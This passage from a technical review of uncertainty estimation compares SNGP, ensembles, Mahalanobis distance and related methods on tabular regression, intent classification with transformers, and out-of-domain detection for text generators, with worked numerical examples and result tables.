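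Every method tracked the spread of the plausible functions better than it tracked the full epistemic uncertainty, because none can measure how far its prediction is from the best one. The methods also did somewhat better when the prior resembled their assumptions. Tree ensembles gained about four places in the ranking when the true function was a sum of trees, while Gaussian processes and neural networks gained less than one place with their matching priors. The top three and bottom two methods were the same for all three priors.

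### Red wine and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues then checked whether OOD detection would rank the methods the same way. They trained each method on white wines, described by 11 chemical measurements such as acidity and sulfur dioxide, and used its epistemic uncertainty to separate unseen white wines from red ones. The labels were again synthetic, with five seeds for each prior.

Red wines as a group lie far from white wines, so the Mahalanobis distance of the raw measurements separates them with an AUROC of 98.2%, and none of the 17 methods did better. To remove this shortcut, Wizgall and colleagues divided the test wines into 20 groups by distance from the training data and kept equal numbers of red and white wines in each, which left about 134 of each colour. The table shows the AUROC before and after matching, in percent.

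| Score | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.2 | 53.7 |
| SNGP | 97.6 | 54.7 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 96.8 | 66.6 |
| Ensemble on subsamples of the data | 96.0 | 63.9 |
| Deep kernel learning | 86.7 | 46.9 |
| Evidential network | 48.2 | 56.9 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 99.7 | 95.4 |

On all wines, the methods ranked in a similar order to the main benchmark. After matching, the two rankings were largely unrelated, and the ensembles came first. The matched red wines still had unusual combinations of measurements, mainly low sulfur dioxide with higher pH and acidity. The ensemble members' predictions differed more for these combinations, but SNGP's uncertainty hardly changed.

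With labels drawn from the Gaussian process prior, the true spread of the plausible functions was 1.36 times as high for the matched red wines as for the white ones. The ensemble's uncertainty was 1.49 times as high, which is close to the true ratio. SNGP's uncertainty was lower for the red wines, at 0.85 times that for the white ones, although the true spread was higher. An exact Gaussian process on the measurements gave a ratio of 1.27, so a method that models distance can still give higher uncertainty for the red wines.

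Among the white wines, however, SNGP's estimates followed the true spread much more closely than the ensemble's, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.37 respectively after accounting for distance from the training data. SNGP was therefore better at ranking familiar wines by how well the data covered them, while the ensemble was better at reacting to a new combination of familiar values.

A method can also score high on OOD detection without estimating epistemic uncertainty correctly. In the matched test with the Gaussian process prior, the true spread separated red from white wines with an AUROC of 64.3%, and the ensemble reached 64.5%. The classifier trained on both colours did far better because wine colour is easy to recognize, even where the data leave little doubt about the value to predict. A method that scored 95% on this test would therefore detect red wine well but measure epistemic uncertainty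 poorly. OOD detection is still the right test when the goal is to detect a particular kind of foreign input, as long as the test inputs resemble those expected in use.

The experiment covers one pair of datasets and few matched wines, so it shows that the two rankings can differ but doesn't show how often they do.

### Does spectral normalization help?

Three differences could explain the gap between SNGP and deep kernel learning (0.65 against 0.38). Only SNGP constrains its hidden layers, which it does with spectral normalization, only SNGP had an output for varying noise, and the two approximate the Gaussian process differently. Wizgall and colleagues therefore tested the effect of constraints separately on eight other neural network methods. They trained each method without a constraint, with spectral normalization, and with strong weight decay (a common way to keep weights small), and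 retuned it each time.

Spectral normalization made the hidden states better at preserving distances between nearby inputs in all eight methods, while weight decay had almost no effect on this. The effect of spectral normalization on the uncertainty estimates depended on the type of method. It raised the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that get their estimates from the hidden states of one network: the evidential network, DEUP and two methods that put a Laplace approximation on the last layer. It made practically no difference for ensembles and dropout, which rely on disagreement between predictions, and it lowered the correlation by 0.08 for SWAG, which samples whole networks from around the end of training. Weight decay achieved at most half of the gain from spectral normalization, and only for the two Laplace methods.

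For the two Laplace methods, a further analysis of the correlation with the spread of the plausible functions found that better distance preservation explained the improvement. This supports the mechanism that Liu and colleagues proposed for SNGP, but the analysis is statistical, and distance preservation was not varied on its own.

The evidence from images is weaker. Postels and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with different regularization strengths and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. They measured how well the uncertainty estimates separated right predictions from wrong ones, and how this correlated with regularization strength. The correlation was 0.58 for SNGP, −0.30 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ, compared with 0.76 for MIR, which does not constrain distances. Stronger regularization also gave no consistent benefit on pictures of clothing or in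 OOD detection. The feature-collapse test by Mukhoti and colleagues does not settle the question either, because it changed the architecture and the normalization together.

Several differences between the studies could explain the results. Distance is reasonably meaningful in a table with 4 to 21 standardized columns, since rows that are close together usually describe similar things. Pixel distance is a poor guide to the content of an image, because shifting a digit slightly can change many pixels without changing what the digit is. Postels and colleagues suspect that this is why constraining pixel distance did not help.

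The studies also constrained their networks to different degrees. Postels and colleagues tried bounds between 1 and 15, all too loose to guarantee any minimum distance between hidden states, while Wizgall and colleagues searched between 0.5 and 3. The digit networks were described as plain stacks of three layers. If they had no residual connections, spectral normalization could limit stretching but not prevent collapse, whatever the bound.

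The studies also compared the scores with different outcomes. Wizgall and colleagues used the true epistemic uncertainty, which distance preservation should help estimate. Postels and colleagues used mistakes, many of which come from overlap between classes, and keeping unfamiliar inputs apart does not help with those.

It is unclear how far the gains on tabular data extend. The benchmark covers only regression, and Wizgall and colleagues leave classification to future work. Their networks had at most four residual blocks and were trained on fewer than 5,000 rows, and the small neural network prior may favour smooth functions. The gains from spectral normalization grew with depth, which suggests that larger networks might benefit more. But the guarantee weakens with every added block, as the two-moons calculation showed, so the trend may not hold for networks with dozens of layers.

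## Do the methods work for transformers that classify text?

A customer-service chatbot sorts each message, or utterance, into one of a fixed set of intents, such as checking a balance or booking a table, and runs the matching action. Some users ask for things the chatbot cannot do, and an ordinary classifier still assigns those requests to one of its known intents. Researchers have tested SNGP and the Mahalanobis distance for detecting such requests with transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

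### From sentence to hidden state

A transformer keeps one hidden state for each token and updates it layer by layer. BERT places a special classification token in front of the text. This token's state draws on all the other tokens, so after the last layer it can serve as a summary of the text. The classifier passes this state through a dense layer, the pooler, and then through an output layer with one logit per class. Fine-tuning trains the output layer and the pre-trained weights together on labelled examples.

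The base version of BERT summarizes a text in 768 numbers. Density scores and SNGP's Gaussian process can use this summary the same way they use an image classifier's last hidden state.

CLINC150, a common test dataset, has 15,000 training utterances across 150 intents, or 100 per intent. With so few examples per intent, a shared covariance is the natural choice. For Gaussian data of this size, the average squared Mahalanobis distance would be only about 8% too large for new utterances that belong to known intents.

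### Where SNGP normalizes BERT

Liu and colleagues normalized only one dense layer in BERT, the pooler. They argued that the transformer layers already preserved distances because BERT had been pre-trained to fill in masked words, and warned that regularizing those layers further might harm accuracy and calibration.

SNGP's lower limit on distances depends on residual connections, and the pooler has none, so normalizing the pooler cannot guarantee that limit. For example, a pooler whose weights are all zero satisfies the normalization's bound but gives every sentence the same output. In BERT, the protection against feature collapse therefore comes from pre-training, and no theorem guarantees it.

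Normalizing the attention layers would not restore the guarantee. In self-attention, each token's new state is a weighted average of all the tokens' states. If each state is a single number x, then token i becomes

f_i = Σⱼ P_ij xⱼ, with P_ij = exp(a xᵢxⱼ) / Σₖ exp(a xᵢxₖ)

where the constant a comes from the layer's weights. Suppose a is 1 and three tokens have the values 0, 10 and −10. The first token gives all three equal weight, so its output is their average, 0. If its value rises to 0.1, the weights change to 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09, and its output jumps to 5.8, which is 58 times the change in the input.

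Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this sensitivity has no upper limit. For a token at 0, the rate of change is 1/N plus *a* times the variance of the N token values. The rate is 67 in the example, and it would be 6,667 if the other two tokens were at 100 and −100. Spectral normalization limits *a* but not the variance.

Limiting the size of the inputs gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant, and BERT limits them in practice by rescaling its hidden states between layers. But the constant then depends on the range of the inputs, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the known bounds also grow with the length of the text. A finite constant is also not enough for SNGP's guarantee, which needs one below 1. Kim and colleagues propose a form of attention that bases its weights on the squared distance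 between tokens and has a Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size. Existing models use the standard form, so switching would mean giving up their pre-trained weights.

### SNGP on out-of-scope requests

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT only on the CLINC intents and tested it on a mixture of in-scope and out-of-scope requests. The table shows averages over ten training runs. Accuracy covers only in-scope requests, while the calibration error (ECE) covers both kinds, so it also reflects confidence on requests that have no correct intent.

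| Method | Accuracy | ECE | OOD AUROC | OOD AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 96.5% | 0.024 | 89.7% | 75.7% |
| Spectral normalization only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 92.2% | 73.3% |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 94.1% | 83.1% |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 96.9% | 88.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 96.1% | 0.021 | 93.8% | 79.9% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 97.5% | 0.013 | 96.4% | 86.2% |
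| Ensemble of 10 SNGP networks | 97.4% | 0.009 | 97.3% | 91.0% |

SNGP matches the ensemble on calibration and on detecting out-of-scope requests, and it takes about a fifth as long per sentence. The ensemble is slightly better at classifying in-scope requests.

Neither of SNGP's two changes works as well alone as both together. The Gaussian process layer without normalization has three times the calibration error of plain BERT, and also normalizing only the pooler brings the error down to 0.014. The combination helps, but this doesn't show that distance preservation is the reason, because the pooler cannot guarantee that distances are preserved.

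### Mahalanobis distance on unseen intents

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) compared the Mahalanobis score with softmax confidence in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. They fine-tuned several networks on three intent datasets, without using any out-of-scope examples for training. Besides CLINC150, they used ROSTD and SNIPS. ROSTD has 12 intents, and its out-of-scope utterances are mostly subjective, vague or emotional. SNIPS has seven intents, some of which they left out of training.

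The best network was RoBERTa, a variant of BERT pre-trained on more, and more varied, data. The table gives its AUROC and the share of in-scope requests that the system would wrongly reject at a threshold that catches 95% of out-of-scope requests.

| Dataset | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, Mahalanobis | Wrongly rejected, softmax | Wrongly rejected, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 97.1% | 98.4% | 11.6% | 6.8% |
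| ROSTD | 99.3% | 99.8% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| SNIPS | 95.3% | 97.6% | 25.5% | 12.3% |

On CLINC150, the Mahalanobis score would reject about 220 fewer of the 4,500 in-scope test requests, even though the gains in AUROC look small. The SNIPS figures are much less certain because they vary widely depending on which intents are left out.

Podolskiy and colleagues also report an AUROC of 97.3% on CLINC150 for a Mahalanobis score on BERT, against 96.9% for SNGP. They took the SNGP figure from Liu and colleagues, who report a spread of 1.0 points, so the two methods are effectively tied. The Mahalanobis score has the practical advantage of needing no new output layer. RoBERTa's softmax confidence alone reached 97.1%, so the choice of pre-trained network can matter as much as the choice of uncertainty method.

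The Mahalanobis score also depends on the network that produces the hidden states. With a convolutional network on SNIPS, its AUROC was 87.1%, compared with 93.7% for softmax confidence.

Some of the remaining mistakes came from the labels. The CLINC150 test set marks a request for today's weather forecast as out of scope, although the dataset has a weather intent. Others came from unsupported requests that resemble supported ones. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the system wrongly accepted a request to read one aloud. It also mistook a question about an actress's age for one about the chatbot's age. Distance from the training data is a poor way to detect an unsupported request that differs from a supported one by a single important word.

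### What fine-tuning does to distances

Podolskiy and colleagues examined the hidden states to find out why the score works. After fine-tuning on CLINC150, the centres of RoBERTa's 150 classes were almost perpendicular to each other, and their distances from the origin varied by only about 1%. The training utterances clustered tightly around these centres. In the convolutional network, the centres pointed in more similar directions and their lengths varied more.

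Since there are far fewer classes than dimensions, familiar utterances occupy only a small part of the hidden space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of one term per direction, yᵢ²/λᵢ, where yᵢ is the deviation from the centre along direction i and λᵢ is the variance of the training data there. A deviation of 0.5 adds about 0.06 in a direction with a variance of 4 but 25 in a direction with a variance of 0.01. Out-of-scope utterances stood out mainly beyond the first 150 directions, where familiar ones hardly vary.

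Without fine-tuning, the same plots showed almost no difference between in-scope and out-of-scope utterances, so fine-tuning helped here. This may seem to contradict the earlier account of feature collapse, in which training on class labels discards information about unfamiliar inputs.

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) reach a different conclusion. They report that distance scores on pre-trained language models without fine-tuning almost perfectly detect text from a different domain than the reference data, and do better than scores on fine-tuned models.

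The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 are still short requests to an assistant. Nothing in pre-training makes a model place "read my messages" further from the supported requests than they are from each other, so the model needs the labels to learn which differences matter. News articles differ from such requests in vocabulary, length and style, which a pre-trained model already represents. Fine-tuning may discard some of those differences because they don't help to separate the intents. Someone who expects both kinds of unfamiliar text could keep a copy of the original model and compute a distance in each model, which requires a second forward pass.

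Podolskiy and colleagues warn that too much fine-tuning could spoil the geometry if the network overfits. Distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one, hurt softmax confidence but not the Mahalanobis score.

They also fitted one Gaussian to all the training utterances, ignoring the labels, and it did about as well as one centre per intent. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts this label-free distance as background, so on a fine-tuned text classifier it could remove much of the useful signal. Ren and colleagues' image results fit this, since the relative version lost its advantage once they had fine-tuned the vision transformer on the classes.

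### Few labels and bad labels

The label-free Gaussian also degraded less when Podolskiy and colleagues reduced the training data, perhaps partly because it estimates one centre instead of 150. If the features were Gaussian, then with ten utterances per intent and 768 features, the average squared distance of new utterances with familiar intents would be nearly three times too large with separate centres and about twice too large with one.

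With five utterances per intent, even the shared covariance has no inverse. CLINC150 would supply 750 utterances, and estimating 150 centres would leave only 600 independent deviations, fewer than the 768 dimensions. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that the ordinary Mahalanobis score performs poorly with few labelled examples and proposes a shrinkage estimate of the covariance instead. With this estimate, developers of a new chatbot can use the score when they have written only a handful of examples for each intent.

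A few wrong labels or odd examples can also inflate the covariance. Suppose that 95 of a class's 100 examples have values around 0 in some direction, and five mislabelled ones have values around 10, with a variance of 1 in each group. The fitted mean is 0.5 and the fitted variance is 5.75. An unfamiliar input at 5 then has a squared distance of 3.5, compared with 25 if the mislabelled examples were left out.

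Robust density estimation, which Yoo and colleagues introduced in 2022 to detect text that someone has altered to fool a classifier, changes the fit in two steps:

1. Reduce the hidden states to fewer dimensions with a form of PCA. Going from 768 to 100 dimensions cuts the number of distinct covariance entries from 295,296 to 5,050.
2. Estimate each class's mean and covariance with the minimum covariance determinant method. This looks for the subset of examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, meaning the most compact cloud, and fits the Gaussian to that subset.

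In the example, the most compact subset excludes the five mislabelled values, so the distance returns to about 25 once the estimate is corrected for the trimmed tails.

Ordinary PCA keeps the directions in which the training data vary most, but in fine-tuned RoBERTa the out-of-scope utterances stood out in directions with little variance. Keeping only the first 100 directions on CLINC150 could therefore discard most of the evidence that an utterance is out of scope. Yoo and colleagues use kernel PCA, which works with similarities between examples and may retain some of that evidence.

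### Errors on familiar text

A system that answers only when it is likely to be right has to detect errors as well as unfamiliar text. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev et al., 2022) compares how well different methods separate wrong predictions from right ones in text classification and in finding names in text. It proposes two methods that need little compute, one of which came close to or even beat methods that need much more. *Uncertainty estimation for time series classification* (2024) applies the same test of error detection to transformers that classify variable stars.

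Many errors, however, involve familiar but ambiguous text. Whether a comment is toxic, for example, can depend on tone, context and the reader, so two people may label the same comment differently, and collecting more comments would not resolve the disagreement.

Such ambiguity barely changes a density score. Suppose a classifier has 768 features, and toxic and acceptable comments form Gaussian clusters whose centres are four standard deviations apart along one direction. A comment exactly halfway between them has a softmax probability of 0.5, the most uncertain value possible. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from either centre averages 771, compared with 768 for an ordinary comment. This difference of 3 is small compared with the random variation in the other directions, which has a standard deviation of about 39. The distance would therefore detect halfway comments with an AUROC of about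 0.52.

The halfway comment is also not rare if the training data include many ambiguous examples. A better density model would then assign it a higher density, and so an even lower uncertainty.

SNGP handles this case better than a pure distance score, because either a small logit or a large variance lowers its confidence.

### Combining two rankings

In *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023) found that leading methods, which estimated only epistemic uncertainty, did poorly on tasks such as toxicity detection and sometimes worse than simple baselines. Their method, HUQ, similarly combines two separate scores, an epistemic one such as the Mahalanobis distance and an aleatoric one such as softmax entropy.

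HUQ replaces each score with its rank among a set of examples and takes a weighted average of the ranks. Adding the two scores directly would not work because their scales differ. A squared distance may be around 768, while the entropy of two classes is at most 0.69.

The table shows this with equal weights for six invented comments. A rank of 1 means the least uncertain.

| Comment | Classifier | Squared distance (rank) | Entropy (rank) | Average rank |
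|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insult | right | 710 (1) | 0.02 (1) | 1 |
| Blunt complaint | right | 735 (2) | 0.12 (4) | 3 |
| Long thank-you note | right | 770 (4) | 0.08 (3) | 3.5 |
| Comment in an unfamiliar language | wrong | 1,320 (6) | 0.04 (2) | 4 |
| Sarcastic compliment | wrong | 750 (3) | 0.68 (6) | 4.5 |
| Rude joke between friends | wrong | 780 (5) | 0.61 (5) | 5 |

Suppose a human moderator has time to check three comments. Ranking by distance would select the comment in an unfamiliar language, the joke and the thank-you note, but miss the sarcasm. Ranking by entropy would select the sarcasm, the joke and the complaint, but miss the comment in an unfamiliar language. Averaging the two ranks would select all three comments that the classifier got wrong.

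The full method also sets thresholds on both scores. It ranks clearly familiar inputs by their aleatoric score alone, so small differences in distance don't affect their order. It ranks the rest by the weighted average. In the example, this would keep the thank-you note from ranking higher just because it is slightly longer than usual.

Ranks also discard the size of the differences between scores. The comment in an unfamiliar language has the highest distance rank whether its squared distance is 1,320 or 13,200, and if the entropy rank has too much weight, the classifier's unwarranted confidence can outweigh even an extreme distance. With a weight of 0.8 on entropy, the comment's weighted average rank drops to 2.8, below the blunt complaint at 3.6, and the moderator would no longer see it. The best weight depends on how many errors come from ambiguity and how many from unfamiliar text, and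 the second number can't be measured on a validation set drawn only from familiar text.

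## Can a distance-aware output layer be added to a generative language model?

SNGP suits text classifiers fairly well. A classifier has a few hundred classes at most and a fixed training set for computing the variance, and it is small enough to retrain with spectral normalization. A generative language model has none of these properties. Its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and there may be more than 100,000 of them. Pretraining usually goes through most of the text only once and normally doesn't include spectral normalization.

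### An even guess over 128,000 tokens

Far from its training data, SNGP's predictions approach a uniform distribution over the classes. Liu and colleagues justify this by assuming that the classes all differ in meaning, but a language model's classes are tokens, and some, such as "big" and "large", mean almost the same thing. Sampling from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary would also produce gibberish. A language model that writes "I'm not sure", as people do when they don't know an answer, has to give high probability to each of those tokens in turn.

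A large vocabulary also magnifies the effect of SNGP's variance correction. Suppose one token has a logit of 15 and the other 127,999 have a logit of 0, which gives the first token a probability of 0.96. With a variance of 10, the mean-field formula shrinks its logit to 6.8 and its probability to 0.007, so sampling would almost always pick one of the other tokens. With ten classes, the same correction would leave the top class at 0.99. A text generator would need a much smaller variance, or it could leave the token probabilities unchanged and report the variance as a separate score.

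### Which text counts as the training data?

SNGP computes its precision matrix during the last epoch, but pretraining has no separate last epoch if it makes only one pass over the text. The moving average that Liu and colleagues use for large datasets would work on an endless stream of text. But if it keeps 0.999 of the old matrix at each minibatch, a minibatch from 5,000 steps ago has less than 1% of the weight of the current one. The variance would then measure distance from the most recent few thousand minibatches, and a subject that came up only early in training would look unfamiliar.

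Alternatively, the developer could freeze the finished model and run a sample of its training text through it again, but a large sample can make the variance tiny even for unfamiliar inputs. An exact Gaussian process keeps a high variance far from the data, however much data there is. SNGP's 1,024 random features span only 1,024 directions, and enough data can reduce the variance in all of them. If the sample has a billion tokens, σ is 1, the factor p̂(1 − p̂) averages 0.1, and the features spread evenly over the directions, each direction has a precision of about 98,000. Every input then gets a variance of about 0.00001, even one unlike anything in the sample. Real hidden states don't spread evenly, so the variance could still rank inputs, but it would be too small to affect any probability. Raising σ doesn't help, because it increases the squared features and the precision by the same factor,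 which cancels out in the variance.

### The memory for a covariance

The table shows the size of SNGP's covariance for 1,024 features and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, at four bytes per number.

| What the layer stores | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of all weights for all tokens | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 69 petabytes |
| One covariance per token | 134 billion | 537 gigabytes |
| One covariance shared by all tokens | 1.05 million | 4 megabytes |

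Only the shared version is practical. Computing its variance adds little to the 524 million multiplications per token that an ordinary output layer already needs for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) writes SNGP's logits as a Gaussian whose covariance is a single variance times the identity matrix. Every token's logit therefore has the same variance, and the logits of different tokens are uncorrelated.

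Sharing a covariance discards much larger differences in variance in a vocabulary than in the cat, dog and bird example. Suppose there is a single feature, equal to 1 at each of 1,000 training positions, and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Dijon" 0.0001 at each. Separate covariances would give the logit for "Paris" a variance of 0.011 and the logit for "Dijon" a variance of 0.91, because the data are enough to establish that "Dijon" is rare in this position but not how rare. The shared covariance gives both a variance of 0.011.

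The missing correlations matter for the uncertainty of whole answers. If a model knows little about a person, its probabilities for that person's birthplace, employer and year of death are all unreliable for the same reason. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and the logarithm of each token's probability has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent, the logarithm of the whole answer's probability has a standard deviation of 0.9, or a factor of 2.4. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 4, or a factor of 55. With the shared covariance, the errors at two positions are modeled as nearly independent whenever the likely tokens there are different.

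### Many wordings, one meaning

Even a perfect variance for every token would not give the uncertainty of an answer, because a model can vary its wording without changing the answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and every response a model might give names Canberra. The response could still start with "Canberra" (probability 0.4), "The" (0.3), "It" (0.2) or "Australia's" (0.1). The entropy of this first token is 1.28 nats, and if the response is just "Canberra" and a full stop, the average per token is 0.64. Another model always writes "The capital of Australia is" and then continues with "Sydney" with a probability of 0.55 or "Canberra" with 0.45. Its entropy is 0.69 at that one position and almost zero at the other six, so its average is 0.10, which is lower than the first model's even though its answer is often wrong.

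Logit variance has the same weakness because it also describes one token at a time, given the text so far. Once the model has written "Sydney", the full stop after it is a familiar token in that context.

The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that express it:

P(meaning) = Σ over wordings of Πₜ p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Epistemic uncertainty about the answer is how much this sum would change under other plausible weights. A last-layer method can compute part of it with little computation, because the hidden states depend on the tokens but not on the output weights. The method can therefore draw many sets of output weights and rescore a finished answer without rerunning the hidden layers. But each additional wording has its own hidden states and needs its own forward passes, so the method loses its speed advantage over sampling several answers.

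### Plex: a Gaussian process layer on T5

Some tasks avoid the wording problem because every answer has exactly one correct spelling. In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested SNGP's output layer on such tasks. They used versions of T5 with about 77 million, 250 million and 880 million weights. T5 is a language model that reads text with one stack of transformer layers and writes its output token by token with another.

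Limited computing power ruled out pretraining T5 with the Gaussian process layer, so the layer was added to the publicly released T5 weights only for fine-tuning. In image models, using the layer in both pretraining and fine-tuning worked about as well as using it in fine-tuning alone, so leaving it out of T5's pretraining may not have made much difference.

They also left out spectral normalization, arguing that the hidden states of a large pretrained network already reflect distance in meaning. Their main comparison doesn't test this claim, because none of its eight T5 variants uses spectral normalization. With BERT, normalizing a single layer had clearly improved the calibration of the Gaussian process version.

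The task closest to text generation was intent recognition with a three-token output. For example, a request to order dinner through Uber Eats should produce the tokens for food delivery, Uber and order. The dataset has over 50,000 utterances and about 260 intents. Tran and colleagues measured uncertainty as the average entropy of the three next-token distributions, and tested it on two kinds of unsupported request. The first kind had nothing to do with any supported service. For the second, they removed a fifth of the intents in each supported domain from training and tested on requests with those intents.

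The table gives the results for the 250-million-weight model, in percent. BatchEnsemble is a substitute for a full ensemble that uses less memory and computation. Its members share one weight matrix, and each rescales the matrix's entries in its own simple pattern.

| Method | Unrelated requests, AUROC | Unrelated requests, AUPR | Removed intents, AUROC | Removed intents, AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
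| Plain T5 | 98.7 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 53.5 |
| Gaussian process layer | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.4 | 55.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.8 | 98.9 | 91.7 | 61.6 |
| BatchEnsemble | 99.9 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 62.7 |
| BatchEnsemble with Gaussian process layer | 99.7 | 98.6 | 89.0 | 54.3 |
| Ensemble | 99.1 | 95.5 | 88.4 | 55.8 |
| Ensemble with Gaussian process layers | 99.9 | 99.7 | 91.6 | 62.5 |

The Gaussian process layer reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 1.3% to 0.3% on unrelated requests. On removed intents, which are harder and more realistic, it gained only 0.7 points. That could easily be chance, since the comparison doesn't include the spread between training runs. Dropout and BatchEnsemble, which vary the hidden layers as well, gained three to four points. Adding the Gaussian process layer to BatchEnsemble cancelled most of BatchEnsemble's gain.

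The layer also didn't reliably improve detection of the model's mistakes. On 28 rare intents, the selective prediction score, where 1 is best, fell from 0.862 for plain T5 to 0.828 with the Gaussian process layer. Tran and colleagues conclude that modeling uncertainty in the output layer is enough when the training data are simple, but that modeling it in the hidden layers becomes important when the labels are noisy or very unbalanced. Ordinary text is probably closer to the second case.

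Their recommended model for text combines BatchEnsemble with the Gaussian process layer and ranked among the best across 54 measurements on language tasks. But it is only partly a single-pass method. Tran and colleagues count BatchEnsemble as needing one forward pass, while Liu and colleagues say efficient ensembles of this type still need several.

### Uncertainty about the output weights alone

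The Plex results suggest that the last layer misses something. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, argue that it usually doesn't. They replace a trained network f with a linear approximation around its trained weights θ̂:

f̃(x) = f(x) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

J(x) measures how strongly each weight affects the output. These methods then treat either all the weights θ or only those in the last layer as uncertain.

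Their theory compares how probable the two versions make the training data, for randomly initialized networks whose width grows in proportion to the amount of data. It predicts that the full version is better only when there are far more data points than units in a layer, as in language models, which have trillions of training tokens and layers a few thousand units wide. But in experiments by Wilson and colleagues, this advantage disappeared after training. On regression, classification and language tasks, the last-layer version matched the full one and often came close to an ensemble, with much less computation. They suggest that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves.

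The comparison does not support a conclusion this broad. Both versions stay close to a single trained network, so neither includes a network that learned different features, like the one that recognized cats by fur instead of shape. Their matching results show that the earlier layers add little to this kind of approximation. But Gillis and Trappenberg find the strongest uncertainty estimates only among methods that train several full networks. The last-layer version also keeps the ordinary dense layer, whose variance is a poor measure of distance from the data.

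Wilson and colleagues offer a way around the memory problem, though not the wording problem. The usual Laplace approximation has a separate posterior for each class, and with many classes it needs coarser approximations that make the results worse. Wilson and colleagues instead draw sets of weights from the posterior, using an algorithm that they say scales to large language models. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, ten sets of output weights take 5 billion numbers, compared with 134 billion for SNGP's separate covariances. Each set also covers every token and position, so it could keep the correlations within an answer that a shared covariance discards.

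### Where the layer would fit better

It is unclear whether anyone has trained a decoder language model, the type behind most chatbots, with the full SNGP method. If nobody has, one likely reason is that SNGP replaces the output layer. The pretrained output weights multiply the hidden state directly and would not work on the random cosine features that SNGP computes from it. The developer would have to learn new weights for all 128,000 tokens, and the model might lose some quality. Pretraining again with spectral normalization would cost far more and still would not guarantee that the attention layers preserve distances between inputs. The developer would get a variance for each token, but users want to know whether the answer is right.

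Most of these objections do not apply to a reward model, a language model that developers fine-tune to rate an answer with a single number. It has one output, a fixed set of rated or compared answers as training data, and one final hidden state per answer. The covariance would take 4 megabytes with nothing shared, and the variance would apply to the rating of the whole answer. Adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while the original model stays frozen, solve less of the problem. They make it practical to replay the fine-tuning data, but a generator with an adapter still has its full vocabulary and can word each answer in many ways. These arguments rest on the structure of the method and don't show that the variance would predict bad ratings.

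There is also a way to get the variance without replacing anything. The formula in Plex leaves out the factor p̂(1 − p̂), so the variance is

var(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (I + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹ φ(x)

This depends only on the features, not on the labels or the predicted probabilities. A developer could compute it from the hidden states of a finished model without changing the text it generates. Used this way, it closely resembles the Mahalanobis score, which may be the better choice. In Plex's image experiments, a Mahalanobis score on an ordinary pretrained network separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 98.2%. Softmax confidence on the same network reached 92.9%, or 92.7% with the Gaussian process layer added during fine-tuning.

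## Can hidden-state density reveal unfamiliar inputs to a text generator?

A Mahalanobis score avoids most of SNGP's problems with generated text, but it needs a single vector for each text, and a text generator produces one hidden state per token. It also needs a reference set, and a general-purpose language model has no obvious one.

### From many tokens to one distance

In models such as T5, the usual way to get one vector for the input or the output is to average the last-layer hidden states of the encoder, which reads the input, or the decoder, which writes the output:

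z = (1/L) Σᵢ hᵢ over the L input tokens, and w = (1/T) Σₜ gₜ over the T output tokens

A developer computes z and w for a set of reference texts, then fits one Gaussian to the z values and another to the w values. A single Gaussian is enough for each because there are no classes. The distance of a new z can be computed before the model writes anything, so a system can refuse a request early. Computing the distance of w requires the complete answer.

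*Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways to build the vector. Averaging the last layer gave the most stable results. Taking the largest value of each feature usually did worse, and in one translation test, combining these maximum values with states averaged over all layers reduced the AUROC from 86% to 13%. *TrustMix* (2026) computes a separate distance after each of several blocks and averages the distances. It reports that in deeper networks this gives a better signal than the last layer alone.

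### A news summarizer outside its domain

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested these scores on two models. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarization model, on XSum, a set of BBC articles with short summaries, and trained a smaller transformer to translate English into French.

They used the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD), but fitted its background Gaussian to broad web text instead of the training data, using C4 for summarization and ParaCrawl for translation. They fitted each Gaussian to 10,000 texts for summarization and 100,000 for translation. A negative score means a text is closer to the training domain than to general web text.

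For the output scores, the reference Gaussian describes human-written summaries or translations, and the background Gaussian describes the model's own outputs on web text. Using the model's outputs removes the need for human-written background outputs. It may also sharpen the contrast, because the model's outputs on unfamiliar text often have visible defects.

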